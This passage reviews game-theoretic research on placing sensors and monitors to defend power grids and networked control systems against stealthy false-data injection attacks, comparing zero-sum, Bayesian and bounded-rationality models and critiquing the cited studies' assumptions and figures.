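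One test of the method used a random network of 50 nodes, in which each pair of nodes had an even chance of being linked. There are 20,875 ways to place up to three sensors on this network. Only 20 of them are dominating sets, and a desktop computer found these in under a second. Comparing the 20 sets requires solving a semidefinite program for each of 2,450 pairs of attacked node and target, or 49,000 programs in total. Comparing all 20,875 placements would require about 51 million.

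The best set had a cost of 49.80 and an expected damage of 47.98. The largest expected damage reported for any of the 20 was 48.42, so the final optimisation improved the result by less than 1 per cent. Almost any dominating set would have done. (The published cost and damage differ by 1.82, although three sensors at the stated price of 5 each should add 15. This does not affect the choice between sets of the same size.)

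In simulations, the number of dominating sets of at most three nodes fell as the network grew. Nguyen and colleagues present this as a computational advantage, but it also means that three sensors soon become too few to cover the network. In the same kind of random network, the average number of dominating sets of three nodes is about 37 with 50 nodes and 0.4 with 100. Real grids have far fewer links than these random networks. If no node has more than four neighbours, a 50-node network needs at least ten sensors.

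### Limiting the attacker's energy

A defender with too few sensors for a dominating set still has to put them somewhere. Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira (2024), in *Scalable and Optimal Security Allocation in Networks against Stealthy Injection Attacks*, make the payoff finite for every placement by capping the energy of the attack signals. Their energy-limited output-to-output gain is

V(M, A) = sup ‖p‖² subject to ‖y_m‖² ≤ δ_m for every monitor m and ‖ζ_a‖² ≤ E for every attacked node a.

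Here A is the set of attacked nodes, ζ_a is the attack signal at node a, and p lists every node's state, weighted by the node's importance. The network starts and ends at rest. The defender knows the probability of each possible number of attacked nodes and minimises the sensor cost plus the expected worst-case damage.

Their method finds the best placement without filling in a payoff matrix. Suppose that some non-negative numbers γ_m and ψ_a satisfy

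‖p‖² ≤ Σ γ_m‖y_m‖² + Σ ψ_a‖ζ_a‖²

for every possible attack signal. An attack that stays below the alarm thresholds and within the energy limit can then do at most Σ γ_mδ_m + E Σ ψ_a of damage. The lowest bound of this kind equals the worst case, and a semidefinite program finds it. Since γ_m can be positive only at a monitored node, adding a yes-or-no variable for each node lets a single program choose the monitors and calculate the damage together.

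On 20 random networks of ten nodes with up to three sensors, the cost was within 0.0004 per cent of the result of an exhaustive search. Larger networks take much longer, because the program needs a separate matrix of unknowns for every set of nodes the attacker might hit. At 70 nodes, the largest size the researchers' hardware could handle, the program took 167 minutes on average.

Under a condition on the local controllers, these matrices can provably be diagonal, with N unknowns each instead of N(N + 1)/2. This cut the time at 70 nodes to 2.85 minutes. Evaluating the damage for one set of monitors and attacked nodes in a 500-node network took about 5 seconds instead of 91 minutes.

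This condition is much more restrictive than it looks. With all weights equal to 1, it requires that the damage never exceed the lowest alarm threshold, even without monitors. Since the damage is the sum of the signal energies at all the nodes, the energy at any single node cannot exceed that threshold either. No attack within the energy limit can then set off an alarm, so every placement leaves the same worst case and the cheapest choice is to buy no sensors. The same holds for unequal weights. The fast version is therefore exact only where monitor placement does not affect the worst-case damage. Elsewhere, diagonal matrices still give a valid upper limit on the damage, but the placement that minimises this limit may not be the best one.

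### Monitoring the most central nodes

A cruder shortcut is to monitor the nodes most central to the network. In *Centrality-based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems* (2026, first presented at a conference in 2024), Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira tried three standard measures of centrality. Degree counts a node's links, closeness is higher when the average distance to other nodes is shorter, and betweenness reflects how many shortest paths between other nodes pass through it. A combined method takes the top node by each measure, calculates the damage for each, and keeps the one with the least. The payoff is the total signal energy at all the nodes, with limits on the attack energy and on the energy at the monitor.

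The experiments used random networks of 10 to 20 nodes, with 30 networks of each size, one monitor and one or two attacked nodes. Betweenness was the best single measure.

| Result compared with the optimum | Betweenness | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Extra damage, 10 to 14 nodes (median and 75th percentile) | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Extra damage, 16 to 20 nodes | Mostly under 15% | Mostly under 15% |
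| Reduction in computing time | About 90% | About 70% |

On the standard 14-bus grid, the best place for the monitor is bus 2. Choosing by centrality puts it at bus 4 instead, which raises the damage by less than 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a monitor at bus 8.

No theorem limits how much worse a central node can be than the best placement, and the gap grew with the size of the network. The tests also cover the single-monitor case, where a shortcut is least necessary because a defender with 20 nodes has only 20 placements to compare. With several monitors, the number of placements is far larger.

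### A measure that follows the disturbance

Degree, closeness and betweenness depend only on which nodes are linked, not on how strongly a disturbance spreads. *Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks* (Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira, 2026) uses a measure that includes both. In a positive network, the states, such as water volumes or vehicle counts, never fall below zero. The attacker falsifies the data that some nodes send to their neighbours.

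Let k_ia be the steady change at node i when the attacker adds a constant unit of false data to what node a sends out. Katz centrality gives this number by adding up the effects along all routes from a to i, direct and indirect. If w_i is the weight of node i and the alarm at monitor m tolerates an energy of δ_m², a slow attack on one node, with no energy limit, can do damage of up to

Σ (w_i k_ia)² / max over m in M of (k_ma/δ_m)².

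The numerator sums the harm over all nodes. The denominator measures how strongly the attack shows up at the best-placed monitor. To guard against an attack on a known node a, the defender should therefore monitor the node m with the largest k_ma/δ_m.

With several attacked nodes and an energy limit, the calculation needs one unknown per monitor and one per attacked node, however large the network is. It is exact under much the same condition as before, that no permitted attack could set off an alarm. Without this condition, the slow-attack calculation gives a lower bound on the result of the full semidefinite program, and diagonal matrices give an upper bound. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two bounds on networks of 100 to 200 nodes, with a tenth of the nodes attacked and a tenth monitored. The median ratio of the upper bound to the lower was 1 at every size, and the 75th percentile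 was at most 1.29.

Without an energy limit, the calculation gives a finite answer only if there are at least as many suitably placed monitors as attacked nodes. With fewer monitors, an attacker could add to one signal and subtract from another so that the effects cancel at the monitors but not elsewhere. This is a real danger in general, but the requirement is overcautious for the paper's attacker, who can send only non-negative signals, and these cannot cancel.

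The method chooses monitors without solving any optimisation problem. For each set of nodes the attacker might hit, it finds the combinations of slow signals that do the most damage and the node where each combination is most visible. That node's score is the damage divided by the visibility. The defender monitors the nodes with the highest total scores, and adds more until there are enough suitable monitors for every possible attack.

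On 100 random networks of 20 nodes and 100 of 30 nodes, the method's median damage was close to that of the best placement within the budget. However, the method usually used one sensor more than the budget allowed, and occasionally many more, so the comparison makes it look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues guarantee that the chosen monitors meet the requirement above, but not that they are the best ones.

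### One plan against every split of the attack

*Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues, 2026) studies a small power system with a generator and a battery. The defender first chooses a safe set, a region of frequency and power deviations within which the controller must keep the system. The attacker sees this choice and divides a budget between disturbing the frequency and disturbing the power. The payoff is a safety margin, which is how far inside the set's boundary the controller can keep the system at the next step.

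If the controller can observe each disturbance before responding, the best safe set leaves a margin of 0.64 when the attacker puts the whole budget into either channel. Splitting the budget evenly is a weaker attack, which leaves a margin of 0.76. Athanasopoulos and colleagues prove that, in games of this kind, some extreme allocation of the budget is always a best reply, so only a few attacks need to be checked.

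The defender does not divide protection between the channels here, so the result bears only indirectly on where to put sensors. But the order of moves matters in the same way, because the defender must choose one safe set that holds up against every attack. Finding the best set for each group of attacks separately, then taking the lowest resulting margin, can make the system look safer than it is.

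## Is the conflict really zero-sum?

A zero-sum model of meter protection assumes that the attacker values exactly what the defender loses, that both sides agree on what each attack is worth, and that both make the best possible choices. Each assumption is open to doubt. A trader who manipulates prices wants to make money, not cause damage. An outsider rarely knows what a lost line would cost the utility, and people under pressure make mistakes.

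The usual reply is that the defender doesn't need these assumptions. The equilibrium defence keeps the expected loss from every attack in the payoff matrix at or below V, the value of the game. An attacker who acts out of greed, ignorance or habit still picks one of those attacks or a mixture of them, and the expected loss from a mixture is an average of the losses from its attacks, so it can't exceed V either.

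This guarantee holds only if the matrix records the defender's own loss correctly and lists every possible attack, and if the attacker does not see which plan the defender has drawn. If the entries are megawatts of estimation error, as in the five-bus market, the guarantee covers that error but not the defender's loss in dollars.

A defender who relies on the guarantee can also lose more than necessary. In the game with two meters and one guard, suppose the attacker gains only from false readings at meter 1 and always attacks there. The equilibrium defender guards meter 1 a third of the time and loses 2/3 on average. A defender who knew where the attacker would strike would always guard meter 1 and lose nothing. The equilibrium defence has the same average loss against every attack that the equilibrium attacker might use, so it cannot exploit an attacker who favours one of them.

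### Costs that each side bears alone

A cost that only one side bears and the other cannot change has no effect on the other side's best reply, as with false alarms in the alarm-threshold game. So a game in which both sides bear such costs but put the same value on the damage has the same equilibria as some zero-sum game.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Enhanced Bayesian Game Defense Framework for Electrical-Thermal Coupled Integrated Energy Systems*, study a system that supplies both electricity and heat. Their payoffs are

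attacker: α₁|ΔP| + α₂|ΔT| − C_A

defender: −β₁|ΔP| − β₂|ΔT| − C_D,

where ΔP and ΔT are the disturbances in power and temperature, and C_A and C_D are the costs of attack and defence. They call the game non-zero-sum. But if α₁/α₂ equals β₁/β₂, it has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. The conflict differs in substance only if one side cares relatively more about heat than the other does.

However, a game that shares its equilibria with a zero-sum game may not keep the guarantee. Suppose attacking meter 2 in the two-meter game costs the attacker 0.5. Meter 2 is then less attractive, so the equilibrium defender guards each meter half the time. This does not reduce the defender's expected loss, which is still 2/3 because the attacker's probabilities have not changed. But that loss is no longer guaranteed as a maximum, since an attacker who does not mind the cost could attack meter 2 every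 time and raise the expected loss to 1.

Knowing the attacker's costs helps a defender who can announce, before the attack, how often each meter will be guarded. If the defender commits to guarding meter 2 slightly more than half the time, meter 1 becomes the better target and the expected loss falls to about 0.5. In a zero-sum game, the announcement would make no difference.

### A household that cheats its neighbours

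Pilz, Baghaei Naeini and colleagues (2019; preprint 2018) give a fuller example of an attacker who wants money in *Security attacks on smart grid scheduling and their defences*. In their game, 25 households with batteries each send the utility a forecast of their demand, and a scheduling program uses the forecasts to plan when the batteries charge. Electricity costs more when total demand is high. One household, the attacker, falsifies its neighbours' forecasts so that their batteries charge at the wrong times and electricity is cheap when the attacker wants it.

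Over a simulated year, the most profitable attack cut the attacker's bill by 35.7 per cent and raised the other households' bills by 54 per cent. If all the households have similar bills, the 24 neighbours together lose about 36 times what the attacker saves. The utility's revenue rises by 50.3 per cent, so in the short run it makes money from the attack. Its losses come from a less even load, which costs more to supply, and from customers who eventually leave.

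The utility chooses whether to monitor the total forecast hour by hour. The attacker chooses a strong attack, a weak one that monitoring would miss, or none. Each cell below gives the utility's loss and then the attacker's net gain.

| | Weak attack | Strong attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility monitors | M + L_w; L_w − C_w | M + R; −C_s | M; 0 |
| Utility does not monitor | L_w; L_w − C_w | L_s; L_s − C_s | 0; 0 |

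M is the cost of monitoring, R is the cost of responding to a detected attack, L_w and L_s are the losses from weak and strong attacks, and C_w and C_s are the costs of mounting them. The two sides' payoffs differ mostly by costs that only one side bears. Only R, which the utility pays when it catches a strong attack, keeps the game from having the same equilibria as a zero-sum game.

If a weak attack earns the attacker at least as much as an undetected strong one, the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, in which the attacker uses the weak attack and the utility does not monitor. Otherwise the game has only a mixed equilibrium. Pilz and colleagues found that this was the case for every attack they simulated that monitoring could catch at full strength.

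In their numerical example, the attacker's normal bill is 100. A strong attack saves the attacker 35.7 and costs 10, while a weak one saves 1.7 and costs 1.6. Monitoring costs the utility 10, and responding costs it 20. In equilibrium, the utility monitors 71.7 per cent of the time, and the attacker uses the strong attack 63.7 per cent of the time and the weak one otherwise. The attacker expects to gain 0.1 and the utility expects to lose 23.4.

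The utility can do much better by announcing its policy.

| Utility's policy | Loss from a strong attack | Loss from a weak attack | Loss if the attacker knows the policy and seeks profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never monitor | 35.7 | 1.7 | 35.7 |
| Monitor 75% of the time | 31.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Always monitor | 30.0 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

Monitoring 75 per cent of the time makes the strong attack unprofitable, so an attacker who knows the policy chooses the weak one. A utility that wanted a guarantee against any attacker would always monitor, which limits its loss to 30. In this example, constant monitoring also deters the strong attack, and the utility loses only 2.5 more than under the 75 per cent policy.

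Pilz and colleagues set the utility's loss equal to the attacker's saving to simplify the analysis, even though their simulations show that the harm to customers is far greater. If the utility instead counted the neighbours' extra bills, about 1,300 on this scale, as its loss from a strong attack, the equilibrium monitoring probability would stay at 71.7 per cent, but the probability of a strong attack would fall from 64 per cent to less than 1 per cent. In a mixed equilibrium, each side's probabilities have to make the other side indifferent between its options, so they depend on the other side's payoffs. To calculate its own equilibrium strategy in such a game, a utility therefore needs to know what the attacker gains and spends.

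The two sides in a zero-sum game also cannot both gain from a deal, because any outcome that is better for one is worse for the other. In *Deception Equilibrium Analysis for Three-Party Stackelberg Game with Insider* (2026), the defender of a power grid sets the salary of an insider, who then chooses the probability of leaking information to outside attackers. A higher salary can leave both the defender and the insider better off, so a two-player zero-sum model would miss a useful defence.

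### Three attackers who do not coordinate

Sanjab and Saad (2016), in *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries*, model one defender and several attackers who each seek their own profit. The attackers are virtual bidders, who buy and sell power in the day-ahead market and reverse the trades in the real-time market. They profit if false readings move the real-time price in their favor. The defender first chooses which meters to secure. The attackers see this choice and then play a game among themselves, and the defender plans for the most harmful equilibrium of that game.

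Each attacker's payoff is its trading profit minus a cost that grows with the square of its changes to the readings. The defender's loss is the grid's total load multiplied by the typical price change, plus the cost of defence. All the attackers are subject to the same residual test, so a large change by one leaves the others less room to alter readings before the alarm sounds.

Sanjab and Saad simulated three attackers on a standard 30-bus grid. Each could alter three line meters and wanted a different line to appear congested. Whenever one succeeded, the other two lost money. Attacking alone, they cost the defender $11.61, $5.74 and $44.69, about $62 in total. When all three attacked an undefended grid, the defender lost $306. Attackers who hurt each other's profits may therefore still do more harm together than the sum of their separate attacks.

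In this example, securing the best single meter, on line 9, cuts the loss to $11.60, and securing the best two, on lines 4 and 5, cuts it to zero. Securing the meters on lines 4 and 9, where congestion does the most harm, still leaves a loss of $5.74. Lines 4 and 5 are the better pair to secure because the remaining attacks then cancel each other out.

That result depends on the attackers being present and behaving as predicted. If one of them stayed away, the other's attack might no longer cancel out. Treating the attackers as a single player avoids this risk, but only if that player is trying to increase the defender's loss. Three traders who pooled their profits would have a reason to avoid attacks that cost one another money, and might do less harm than three acting alone.

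Sanjab and Saad also consider a defender who cannot predict the attackers' replies and tries protection plans at random until the price changes are small enough to accept. With two meters to secure, a defender who accepts a typical change of up to 5 per cent settles on lines 4 and 9 and loses $5.74. One who accepts up to 10 per cent settles on lines 5 and 9 and loses $11.61. A defender who could predict the replies would lose nothing, so Sanjab and Saad call these losses the price of information.

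### Attackers who are not strategic

The same two researchers drop the assumption of perfect rationality in *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security*. The game itself is zero-sum. Twelve devices send data to a control centre, and false data can make the protection system disconnect a healthy power line. The payoff is the expected cost of the lines lost,

Σ_p f_p Σ_c r_cp κ_c,

where f_p is the cost of losing line p, κ_c is the probability that device c sends bad data, and r_cp is the probability that bad data from c disconnects p. An attack raises κ_c to 1 and protection lowers it to 0. For all other devices, the example assumes κ_c = 1/12. It also assumes that r_cp is 0.25 for the two devices nearest the line and 0.05 for the other ten. These are illustrative figures, not measured failure rates.

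The example uses the PJM five-bus system, which has six lines. A lost line takes 12 hours and $80,000 to restore, and generation is more expensive in the meantime. The attacker targets the two devices nearest one line, and the defender protects the two nearest one line. In equilibrium, the defender protects each of the three lines that are most costly to lose about 30 per cent of the time, the attacker prefers the other three, and the value of the game is $110,240.

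Real attackers may not be able to calculate what a line is worth. The paper therefore considers an attacker who picks a line at random, one who attacks the line carrying the most power, and one who can calculate the costs and attacks the costliest line. None of them thinks about what the defender will do. From the published payoffs, the defender's expected losses in thousands of dollars are:

| Defence | Random attacker | Attacker who hits the busiest line (line 1) | Attacker who hits the costliest line (line 3) |
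|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Always protect line 1 | 110 | 39 | 142 |
| Always protect line 3 | 109 | 140 | 39 |

Predicting the attack correctly saves about $71,000 compared with the equilibrium mix, and predicting it wrongly costs up to about $32,000. Protecting line 1 is worth the risk if the attacker hits it more than 31 per cent of the time, even if every other attack hits the costliest line. There is almost nothing to gain against a random attacker.

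The paper reports that a defender who weighs the possible types of attacker does 78 per cent better than the equilibrium mix when unsophisticated attackers are more likely, and 55 per cent better when sophisticated ones are. The paper's payoff table implies gains of about 14 and 48 per cent for those cases. The gain in the table is larger when sophisticated attackers are more likely, contrary to the reported trend, because the attacker the paper calls most sophisticated always attacks line 3 and is therefore completely predictable.

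Nguyen, Zhu and Teixeira (2025), in *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks*, assign the attacker and the defender levels of reasoning. A level-0 defender places monitors at random. At every level, the attacker chooses the best response to the defender at the same level. A defender at a higher level k chooses the monitors that minimise the sum of the worst damage from attackers at all lower levels and the cost of the sensors. The paper measures damage by the energy-limited output-to-output gain.

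In a simulated network of ten nodes, the attacker picks three nodes and the defender can monitor three. The table compares the damage the defender prepares for, excluding sensor cost, with the damage an attacker of the same level causes.

| Defender's level | Damage prepared for | Damage from an attacker of the same level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None considered | 817 |
| 1 | 13 | 408 |
| 3 | 38 | 713 |
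| 6 | 162 | 673 |
| 11 | 195 | 322 |
| 17 | 316 | 316 |

A defender who has considered only a few attacks badly underestimates the danger. Considering more attacks does not steadily reduce the damage, since the level-3 defender suffers more than the level-1 defender. From level 17 on, neither side changes its choice. By then the defender has considered 17 levels of attack out of 120 possible attack sets and has found the best placement for when the attacker sees the monitors before choosing.

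The attacker's reasoning in this model is hardly limited, because at every level the attacker makes the best response to the defender's actual monitors. Nguyen and colleagues defend this as preparation for the worst case. The levels are therefore more useful for calculating a safe placement, much like column generation, than for describing how people think.

### Not knowing which attacker is out there

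The alarm-threshold game is Bayesian, meaning that the defender assigns a probability to each possible aim of the attacker. In the two-meter game, suppose that with probability r the attacker is a thief who always hits meter 1, and otherwise wants to do as much damage as possible. If r is below 2/3, the defender should keep the original equilibrium mix. The destructive attacker can hit meter 2 often enough to restore the original odds, so knowing about the thief does not help. If r is above 2/3, the defender should always guard meter 1. At r = 0.9, this cuts the expected loss from 0.67 to 0.2.

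Yi and Xu (2024), in *Defense strategy selection based on incomplete information game*, model each side's uncertainty in a separate game. In one, the defender does not know whether the attacker has low or high technical skill. In the other, which is zero-sum, the attacker lacks information and the set of possible attacks changes. They calculate the best defences for both games on a 30-bus test grid. *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense* (2024) gives the two sides separate payoffs and lets the attacker misperceive the system. The zero-sum guarantee still holds when the attacker makes such mistakes, because the attacker still chooses some row of the defender's matrix, though it is harder to predict which one.

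The probabilities can also change with experience. In *Analysis of false data injection attacks in power systems*, Tian, Dong and Wang (2021) update the defender's belief about the attacker's type from past behaviour and the relationships between measurements, and prove that the belief and the equilibrium converge. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) describes the attacker by how aggressive and stealthy it is, and its defender keeps beliefs about such traits. A stealthier attacker leaves the defender less evidence for updating those beliefs.

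Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Incomplete Information Stochastic Game Theoretic Vulnerability Management for Wide-Area Damping Control*, measured how much over-defence results from assuming that the opponent is always hostile. Their attacker jams the links between phasor measurement units and the controllers that damp power swings across a grid, and the defender decides when to run intrusion detection. In simulations on a 39-bus grid, a defender who allowed for the possibility that the opponent was harmless protected the grid as well as one who assumed hostility, and cut the over-defence rate from 40 to 16 per cent.

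### Simulated attackers on test grids

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations in which the researchers also wrote the attacker's rules, though some studies use physical equipment. Yan and colleagues calibrated the thermal part of their model with measurements from a hydrogen-fuelled turbine in a laboratory, but they simulated the attacks on a modified 33-bus test grid. *Game-Theoretic Model for Optimal Cyber-Attack Defensive Decision-Making in Cyber-Physical Power Systems* reports experiments on a power generation testbed, with a defence that needs no information about the attacker. Researchers can use a testbed to study how equipment responds to an attack, but not what real attackers want or how they choose.

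None of the studies described here tested its model against records of real attacks or with human players. Nguyen and colleagues mention the Stuxnet malware found in Iranian industrial systems in 2010 and the 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid, but only as reasons to study the problem. The lack of human players is a particular weakness for the models of limited reasoning, which borrow the idea of reasoning levels from behavioural economics. The studies did not check whether people attacking or defending a grid reason that way.

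To rely on the zero-sum guarantee, a utility needs evidence that the payoff matrix is right, but none about the attacker's psychology. It can gather some of that evidence itself, for example by comparing the predicted cost of losing a line with the cost of past outages. Checking that the matrix includes every possible attack is much harder.
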